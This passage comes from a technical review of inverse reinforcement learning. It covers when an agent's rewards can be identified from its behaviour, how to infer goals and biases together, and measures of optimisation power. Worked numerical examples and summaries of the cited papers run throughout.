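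If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, the method has two stages. First, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. If the agent stays in s rather than switching to s′, then s is at least as good. The better state from each pair goes on to the next round, until only the best state is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In the second stage, for each other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a lottery that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds by halving, as with the lotteries over A, B and C.

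Each experiment reveals a whole policy, so the observer gets answers about many states at once. For ten states, the two tournaments take four experiments each, and ten more experiments determine every reward to within 1/1024 of the range. The total is 18 experiments, compared with up to 93 questions when the observer asks them one at a time. For 100 states, 24 experiments are enough.

Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 always takes the shortest path to square x and stays there. It might also get a smaller reward at square y, but the observer can't tell from this maze. The observer can then build a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y is 4. If the agent goes to y and stays there, the reward at y is at least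 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

They propose choosing the next maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to eliminate. They prove that this rule eliminates nearly as many as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulations, one square of a 10 × 10 grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. For the best single-maze method they found, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

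### Two environments or two discount factors

Two environments can be enough if the agent's choices are noisy in a known way. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for random choices, weighted by a known number λ, which equals 1/β. They assume that its rewards depend only on the state and the action. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v the value of each state:

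R(s, a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the agent takes action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Since v can be anything, one policy leaves one free number per state. With n states and k actions, there are n·k unknown rewards, but the chances in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n free.

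*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same kind of formula for policies that change over time. It narrows the candidate reward functions by assuming structure such as sparsity, where few rewards are nonzero.

Comparing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose every seed sprouts, λ is 1 and the end has a reward of 0. An agent with γ = 0.5 eats the seed 73% of the time, and one with γ = 0.9 eats it 27% of the time, so the log odds of eating are about 1 and −1. The log odds equal the reward for eating minus the reward for planting, minus γ times the reward for harvesting. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers them by 2, so the reward for harvesting is 2/0.4 = 5, and the reward for eating is 3.5 higher than the reward for planting. The choices of either agent alone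 would fit infinitely many combinations of rewards.

Even both agents together don't reveal the separate rewards for eating and planting. Each agent passes through the start only once, so adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing. Cao and colleagues state a condition that excludes such cases. Write γ and γ̃ for the two discount factors, and E and Ẽ for averages over the next state in the two environments. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equations

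w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. If the pair meets this condition, the two policies determine the rewards up to a single added constant, provided that some reward function fits both.

There are n·k equations and 2n unknowns, so the condition tends to hold when the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. It fails if the actions don't affect the next state, because the equations for different actions are then identical. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

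The result relies on the assumption that rewards don't depend on the next state. Without it, the agent might get its reward for reaching the garden, and potential shaping would make this agent indistinguishable, in every environment with the same discount factor, from one that wants the fruit.

Observing an agent in a single environment can be enough to infer its rewards if it faces a known deadline and its rewards don't change over time. The agent has less future to plan for as the deadline approaches, so an observer can separate immediate rewards from later ones by comparing its behaviour in the same state at different times. Cao and colleagues require that the agent can reach every state at a common time, that its possible action sequences divide its time among the states in enough different ways, and that the observer knows the reward at the deadline. If actions have deterministic effects,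 the agent can stay in its starting state, and every state is within d steps of it, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough.

### Agents whose preferences change with time

An agent that discounts exponentially, with the discount factor γ, doesn't change its preference between two future plans merely because time passes. People often seem to discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home.

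At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways in which an agent might handle this:

- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent doesn't foresee the change, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
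- A sophisticated agent foresees the change and goes home without buying.

All three agents have the same rewards. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of softmax versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents leaves ambiguities about the reward similar to potential shaping, but these depend on the environment and have no simple formula.

The ambiguity matters if the observer wants to work out what a person would do with more consistent preferences. Suppose an agent gives the next step a weight of 1/2. If eating the seed and harvesting both have a reward of 2, eating is better by 2 − 1 = 1. If eating has a reward of 3 and harvesting has a reward of 4, eating is again better by 3 − 2 = 1, so a softmax agent behaves identically in both cases. But an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would eat the seed in the first case (2 against 1.8) and plant it in the second (3 against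 3.6).

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly all environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. It arises whenever the observed agent has some influence over which state comes next and its relative weight on the next step differs from γ. Some other reward function then fits its behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, so even unlimited observation in that environment doesn't solve the problem.

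### Predicting the agent elsewhere

An observer may not need to know an agent's exact rewards to predict it well. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. Each time the machine surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The machine aims to keep these surprises few. By this standard, getting the scale of an optimal agent's rewards wrong is harmless. Errors due to potential shaping are also harmless if the discount factor stays the same, as are errors due to redistribution if the transition probabilities stay the same.

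*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results for noisy agents to very general sets of states and actions, including infinite ones. With the starting conditions and transitions fixed, the rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that occur with probability zero. Not knowing the rewards in those situations is harmless only while the agent stays out of them. For example, if a locked room contains something the agent values highly, its behaviour while the door is locked need not show this.

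An agent's behaviour reveals much more about its rewards in some environments than in others. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact condition for determining a softmax agent's rewards up to a constant when they depend only on the state. For every non-constant potential, there must be a state where at least two actions give different averages of the potential over the next states. The two rooms meet this condition because the agent can move to either one. A roundabout that carries the agent to the next state whatever it does fails the condition for every non-constant potential.

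*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same kinds of squares but different layouts. Rewards learned in the first grid also work in the second, but rewards learned only in the second can fail in the first, because the second layout rules out fewer reward functions. Several environments together can support predictions even when they don't determine the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that this is guaranteed when the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

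An agent's environment may also include other agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a follower that chooses its best response to a leader's policy. The follower's response to one policy may not be enough to determine its rewards. In some games, no single policy reveals enough to predict the follower's responses to other policies as accurately as an observer might want. For example, if a seller offers a buyer one fixed price, the buyer's answer shows only whether the most they would pay is above or below that price.

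## When the agent may make mistakes

Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where a pawn can take it, and goes on to lose. She may be a weak player who wanted to win and overlooked the pawn, or a strong player who wanted to lose, perhaps to cheer up a younger opponent. Her moves fit both explanations. In earlier sections the observer could usually assume that the agent picks the best option it knows of, or at least picks better options more often. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer the agent's goal and competence together.

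Watching more games doesn't reveal whether the player wants to win. Suppose she loses to beginners as reliably as a grandmaster beats them. She can't merely be careless, because a careless player would beat some beginners. But she might want to lose and be very good at it, or want to win and pick the worst move every time. The first explanation sounds far more sensible, but both predict the same moves in every future game.

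### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair. The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

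p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward function.

Three extreme pairs fit the chess player, and any other agent:

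- The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever move she makes in each position and 0 to every other move. Its planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. On this account, she wanted to lose her queen to that pawn.
- The anti-rational pair gives −1 to the moves she makes and 0 to the others, and its planner picks the move with the lowest reward. On this account, every move she makes is a mistake.
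- The indifferent pair gives every move a reward of 0, and its planner produces her moves regardless. On this account, she wants nothing.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If p and R are compatible with the observed policy, so are −p and −R, because −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So if the player's moves fit wanting to win and playing badly, they also fit wanting to lose and failing at it in exactly the corresponding way.

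This ambiguity makes it hard to help the agent. Suppose someone suggests moves to the player but can't tell whether she values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, or the reverse. If he helps her win and she wanted to lose, she gets −1 instead of 1, a shortfall of 2. If he tosses a coin to choose which way to help, her expected shortfall is 1 whatever she wants, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the helper follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

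### The argument from simplicity

An observer might hope to reject the extreme pairs as contrived. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, often serves this purpose in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, the extreme pairs turn out to be nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the agent. The argument has three steps:

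1. Take the shortest program that describes any compatible pair. One more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns it into a program for the agent's policy.
2. A few more short instructions turn a program for the policy into a description of each extreme pair. For the rational pair, they reward whatever the policy does and pick the action with the highest reward.
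3. Each extreme pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most the length of the added instructions, which we can call c bits.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 200, each extreme pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, because it can contain the simplest pair. For example, suppose the agent is a chess program that tries to win and looks four moves ahead. The reward function in the rational pair can run that entire program to determine which move to reward.

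A pair and its opposite also differ in length by at most c bits. "Maximise a score of 1 for winning" and "minimise a score of −1 for winning" are about equally long, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the added instructions take at most c bits. The results fail in some contrived languages, such as one that abbreviates the correct pair to a single symbol and makes all the others extremely long. They only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the extreme ones.

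A lot depends on that conjecture. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the correct pair were the simplest, a few added instructions could make the extreme pairs very improbable. This may well be true of the chess program, because its rational pair consists of the program plus a wrapper. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published its referees' reports on an earlier draft of the paper. One referee raised the related objection that c could be large, in which case being within c bits of the minimum would mean little.

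The conjecture is more plausible for human beings. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think that a sensible account of a person's goals and mistakes is complicated:

- Human biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get such details right.
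- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers asked about Allais's two choices, different people considered different answers rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A policy alone can't determine which of these judgements to use.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes for a long time without finding one.

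The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a full description of the person's behaviour already includes the prices they would pay for chocolate and wine. The second matters more, because it suggests that a sensible pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The referee who had objected to the constants found the explanation of this assumption convincing after reading the reply.

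Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If we also count a program's running time, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because its planner never has to evaluate a reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the rational pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but an observer could still explain the agent's choices in half of its situations with one extreme pair and in the other half with another. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal uses simplicity in a more promising way, by weighing the complexity of a utility function against how well the agent performs according to it.

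### What an observer could add

People routinely distinguish other people's goals from their mistakes, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. An observer could assume, for example, that chess players usually want to win, or that people rarely make serious mistakes in simple and familiar tasks.

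Such assumptions fix one half of the pair when the observer is confident about it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of tennis that assumes the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the server's choices then reveal what the server believes about the chances of winning each point.

The observer could also ask the agent. If the chess player says "I didn't see the pawn", most people would conclude that she wanted to win. But her answer is part of her policy, and a player who lost on purpose might say the same to hide it. Still, assuming she is honest is often safe and can correct serious errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts the smoking perfectly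 may still be wrong about what this person values. Self-reports are not fully reliable either, since people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Evidence from inside the agent can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats everything Bob could have except one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his behaviour, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%.

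Reading the program still requires interpretation. A variable named "chance of winning" might not represent the chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no labels. But the interpretation has to fit the program's inner workings as well as its output, so it is more constrained than a planner chosen to fit behaviour alone.

### How much of this was already known

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their first theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. They also note that revealed preference assumes rational behaviour, and economists had faced similar problems for decades. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy depends on the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions, and Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) showed that the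 policy doesn't determine all three. Those results still assume that the agent plans well given its beliefs.

The NeurIPS referees disagreed about the paper's novelty. One thought the first part restated Everitt's theorem, but that the argument that simplicity doesn't help was new and important. This seems right. The first theorem is nearly trivial, as its one-line proof suggests, and the second part addresses the most natural reply to it.

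Someone could also object that a pair and its opposite are one theory in two notations, since no behaviour distinguishes them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, answers with a comparison to physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Believing in the angels wouldn't change our predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite things to someone who wants to help. A commenter gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps the person likes coffee, or perhaps they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. Someone with strange ideas about mistakes could even argue that people who have never tried heroin are wrong to avoid it, because they would want it after trying it.

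### Inferring goals and biases together

An observer who assumes that the agent makes mistakes of a known kind can learn from those mistakes. Suppose a woman can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical doughnut shops. The nearer shop is three steps away. The other is four steps away in a different direction, and the café is two steps past it. She walks towards the café, reaches the second doughnut shop and goes in. If she discounted exponentially, knew the town and made no random errors, she would have gone to the nearer shop or walked all the way to the café.

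Suppose instead that she gives a meal d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + d), like the gym member in the previous section, and doesn't foresee how this will affect her later. If doughnuts are worth 6 and the café is worth 12, then at the start the café is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, and the nearer shop is worth 6/4 = 1.5. At the door of the second shop, doughnuts are worth 6 and the café only 12/3 = 4. This explains her route. An observer who knows that doughnuts are worth 6 can also infer from the route that the café is worth between 10.5 and 18, because a lower value wouldn't have attracted her and a higher one would have kept her going. The observer would learn less from an agent who walked straight to the café.

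Chan, Critch and Dragan make a similar point in *Human irrationality (2021)*. In one example, a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one is. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so its behaviour does reveal this.

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm for cases like the one with the café. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random noise, along with whether the agent foresees its own changes of preference. It calculates how probable each combination is, given the agent's route. In one test, the agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by a long detour that didn't pass a doughnut shop. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency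 inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared this result with the judgements of 50 people who saw the same three routes. Of these, 27 (54%) thought that the agent preferred the café. Guessing could easily produce that split, so it isn't much support for the algorithm. A different experiment is better evidence that people reason about biases. In it, 120 people were told that the agent knew the town and were shown earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of a new route. Participants without this information more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other.

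### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the biases instead. They simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some agents planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed, or discounted hyperbolically. Each kind also had a version with softmax noise.

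The network learned from 8,000 policies. In one version, the researchers supplied the rewards behind 7,000 of them, and the network inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, they supplied no rewards but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, which built in an initial assumption that the agents were competent. They scored the results by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward those plans earned.

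| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that agents follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with 7,000 known reward functions | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The network that learned from scratch recovered almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, yet it was the best at predicting how optimal agents would behave on new grids. It was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from an optimal planner. Anyone choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring the agents' goals.

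Shah and colleagues were also cautious about the successes, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the agent was optimal, a method with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network with 7,000 known reward functions earned 86.9%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Later work has largely removed that loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of agent. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on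 average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

The method can learn even from an arm that consistently reaches for the mirror image of its goal. Such an arm resembles a player who always makes the worst move, and the network learns from examples with known rewards how to infer the arm's goal from its behaviour. Noise was harder to handle than consistent error because noise destroys information.

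These examples are also the method's main limitation. In the robot experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues normally used 1,280 tasks with known rewards. The new behaviour must also come from the same kind of agent as the examples, and nobody has a set of known goals for a truly unfamiliar agent. An observer could use examples from agents that seem similar, but would then be assuming that the new agent makes the same mistakes.

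### How far an agent plans

Some mistakes come from stopping the search too early. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, though no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. The softmax rule can't explain the change, because the true values of the two routes are the same as before. An agent that can only search a few steps ahead would behave this way.

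Jacob and colleagues therefore infer how long the agent searches as well as what it wants. In simulated mazes with agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, their method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The agents searched exactly as the method assumed, so these results show only that the inference can work in ideal conditions.

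The advantage nearly disappeared on human chess games. The method predicted 44.17% of moves when it grouped players by rating, and the best existing alternative predicted 43.77%. But the inferred amount of search increased with players' ratings and with the time they had per move, which suggests that it measures something real about their planning. Jacob and colleagues could interpret it as skill because they assumed that the players wanted to win. Methods that estimate a player's rating from moves rely on the same assumption, so neither approach would identify a strong player who was trying to lose.

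### Agents that learn and biases that last

An agent's mistakes may also fade as it gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent while it is still learning to act well. The paper considers agents whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and agents whose behaviour approaches a softmax policy. For each kind, it proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that other guarantees are impossible. Either assumption excludes the player who always makes the worst move, because such a player never improves.

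*From Observation to Intervention (2026)* argues that a lasting bias in a person's choices can hide their preferences however long an observer watches. It proves that the observer can solve this problem by intervening when the bias is confirmation bias, in which what people already believe distorts their choices. The observer sets every reward to zero for a block of choices, so differences in reward can't explain what the person does. This helps to separate the bias from the preferences. The observer must control the rewards and know what counts as zero for the agent, which is hard when the agent is unfamiliar.

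### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

All these methods need a model of how the agent turns its goals into behaviour, and no such model is perfectly accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete model of human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer mostly accurate rewards, and work out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate.

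According to Schwarzer and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate shows that a wrong model of the agent almost always leads to wrong reward functions. The softmax model, for example, reliably leads to the right optimal policies only if the agent takes the best action more often than any other. The agent that preferred the café but ate doughnuts on two trips out of three does not meet this condition. A 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

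An observer who overlooks an agent's rare mistakes can badly misjudge its utilities, even when the choices are simple. Suppose an agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and has utilities of 100, 10 and 0 for A, B and C, but one time in a hundred it picks between the two options at random. It chooses A over B about 99.5% of the time, and B over C about as often. An observer who doesn't know about the random picks will infer a utility gap of about 5.3 for each pair and place B halfway between C and A, when it is actually a tenth of the way from C to A. The observer will then expect the agent to prefer B to a 40% chance of A, although the gamble is worth four times as much to the agent.

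In this case, the softmax rule implies a utility gap of about 10.6 between A and C, but the agent also picks A over C only 99.5% of the time. The observer could tell from this mismatch that the model is wrong, but not how to correct it. The agent might be making occasional mistakes, or C might be worth more to it when the alternative is A.

A small error in the discount factor can also matter. The agent from the previous section could eat a seed for a reward of 3 or plant it and harvest fruit worth 5. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 might infer a reward of 900 for reaching the garden and −995 for harvesting, which makes planting worth 900 − 0.9 × 995 = 4.5, the correct value. But if γ is really 0.91, these rewards make planting worth about −5.5, so the agent should eat the seed, even though it should still plant under the true rewards. The observer could reduce this risk by preferring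 moderate rewards, but that adds another assumption about the agent.

When Shah and colleagues modeled agents as optimal, their network obtained 87.3% of the maximum reward for agents that were optimal, but only 8.5% for agents with softmax noise. Modeling optimal agents as having softmax noise did much less harm, and the network still obtained 73.9%. Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent had. For example, someone who takes the bus on a day without trains may seem to prefer buses. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

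Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found in experiments that wrong models of human biases could cause large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. An observer who knows roughly how an agent goes wrong is therefore usually better off using that knowledge than ignoring it, even though Hong's result rules out a general guarantee.

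## Measuring intelligence when the goal is known

Suppose the observer knows that the chess player in the previous section wants to win. Then leaving her queen where a pawn could take it was a mistake, and the observer only has to work out how skilled she is. Doing so requires a scale that applies beyond chess and a way to tell skill from luck, knowledge and effort.

### Optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a scale in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The observer counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as x, the outcome it reached, and calculates

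OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

If there are 10,000 equally weighted outcomes and the agent reaches the best one, its optimisation power is log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Reaching the tenth best gives about 10 bits, because ten outcomes are at least that good. The 5,000th gives 1 bit and the worst gives none. Each extra bit means the agent hit a target half the size. In *Optimization*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky says that an agent with 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target.

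The formula needs only the agent's ranking of the outcomes, the part of its preferences that choices reveal most reliably. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a later project, also defines optimisation using only an ordering.

An agent's goal limits how high it can score. An agent that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can score only about 1 bit, even if it destroys the coin and then searches the universe to make sure. An agent that likes every outcome equally scores zero.

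Luck can also produce a high score. An agent that picks one of the 10,000 outcomes at random averages 1.44 bits, and gets one of the ten best once in a thousand tries. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that an observer who knows the probabilities could instead score the agent's plan by how few of the possible plans have at least as high an expected utility. King Carl's attack on the Russians would score badly by this measure, with or without the blizzard. But scoring plans requires a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes.

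### The best of N options

A score in bits doesn't measure how sure the observer should be about the agent's skill, and it can mislead. If every agent of some kind scores at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that no such agent produced it, even though chance alone would rarely produce a score that high.

One way to get a margin of error is to treat the agent as if it had drawn N options at random and taken the best, so that a larger N means more skill. Let q be the share of all options that are worse than the chosen one. The chance that N random options all fall at or below that point is q^N. The derivative of this with respect to q is the likelihood of N:

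L(N) = N·q^(N−1)

The likelihood is highest at N = −1/ln q. For the tenth best of 10,000 outcomes, q is 0.999, so N is about 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so for a single choice the estimate agrees with optimisation power.

A single choice is weak evidence, though. An agent with an N of 25 does at least this well one time in forty, and an agent with an N of 3,700 does this well or worse equally often. Any N between 25 and 3,700 is therefore reasonably compatible with the observed choice.

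To combine k choices, the observer multiplies their likelihoods, and the best estimate becomes

N = −k / (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₖ)

If the estimate of N is 1,000, the 95% range shrinks to about 480 to 1,700 with ten choices and about 810 to 1,200 with a hundred. These ranges assume that the choices are independent and that the agent behaves as if it picks the best of N draws. Nine choices at 0.999 and one at 0.9 give an N of only 87, because an agent that always took the best of 1,000 options would practically never do as badly as 0.9. An observer who thinks the agent is excellent but occasionally careless needs a model that allows for slips.

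The reliability β in the softmax rule could also measure skill, but it depends on the sizes of the utilities. If the observer replaces the utilities with percentiles, the two models make nearly the same predictions for large N, with β = N − 1. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines optimising power more generally, as a number k that transforms an initial distribution over states of the world. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows it concentrates on the states the agent values.

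### What would have happened otherwise

Outcomes in the real world aren't equally likely, so the observer has to decide what to compare the agent with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, such as the observer's beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing. Optimisation power is then −log₂ of the default chance of an outcome at least as good. If someone in Berkeley has a one in four chance of ending up with a taco anyway, getting one counts as 2 bits of optimisation. In a desert, where the chance might be one in a million, it counts as about 20 bits.

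A commenter on that post objects that the score can have little to do with difficulty. If one button brings about the best possible world and another next to it delivers a taco, pressing the first earns far more bits, even though both are equally easy to press.

The default distribution also depends on what the observer knows. Alex Altair's draft *introduction to optimization* imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and all roll towards the same spot. This surprises someone who can't see the ground, but not someone who knows there is a crater. Altair accepts that there isn't always one objective way to measure optimisation, and that the more an observer knows about a system, the less surprising its results will be.

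Defenders of Yudkowsky's measure reply that the default should describe what the observer would expect if no optimiser were present. That expectation can be hard to work out. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. With 20 junctions and three ways to go at each, there are about 3.5 billion routes. If 3,500 of them lead to the airport, the friend scores about 20 bits compared with a driver who turns at random. But the visitor expected to reach the airport whatever route the friend took, and measured against that expectation, the friend scores almost nothing. To construct the random driver, the visitor has to set aside their belief in the friend's competence and keep every other belief, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent.

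### Easy targets and brute force

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that the size of a target doesn't show how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if a smooth slope leads to it. A marble that rolls to the lowest of a million positions in a bowl scores about 20 bits, while a burglar who finds the combination of a four-digit lock scores only 13.3, even though nothing guided the search.

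One reply was that some transformation would turn the hard space into an easy one, so an observer could compare the two targets fairly. For example, we could list all the combinations with the right one first. Legg answered that anyone who could do this had already solved the problem, so the transformed version would no longer test anything.

Another critic compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but almost anyone would call this task harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately think of a short program that does it, and that it would be harder than the second for someone who could only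 try sequences and be told whether each was right.

Defending the measure this way, as a measure of results, means conceding Legg's main point. Two agents that score the same number of bits in different spaces may differ enormously in skill. Their scores are more informative when both face the same problems.

Optimisation power also ignores the resources used, so exhaustive search gets the highest possible score on any problem it has time to finish. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing optimisation power, the ability to bring about preferred outcomes, from intelligence, the ability to do so efficiently and in many domains. Someone who loses their arms and legs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed so much time and material to produce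 its designs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he quotes a similar definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which refers to the best use of limited resources, including time.

Simply dividing bits by checks also has a flaw, because it can rank a program that barely searches above programs that search well. If one program checks all 10,000 options and finds the best, while another checks 100 and finds the tenth best, they earn about 0.0013 and 0.1 bits per check. The second is rated far more intelligent, as it should be. But a program that takes the first option it sees averages 1.44 bits for a single check and beats both. A better method is to give agents the same budget and compare their results, ideally for several budgets. Economists would call the resulting curve a production function, and in this debate the approach is associated with Robin Hanson.

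Even equal budgets don't remove differences in knowledge, such as knowing the password to an enormous abandoned bank account.

### Using the sizes of utilities

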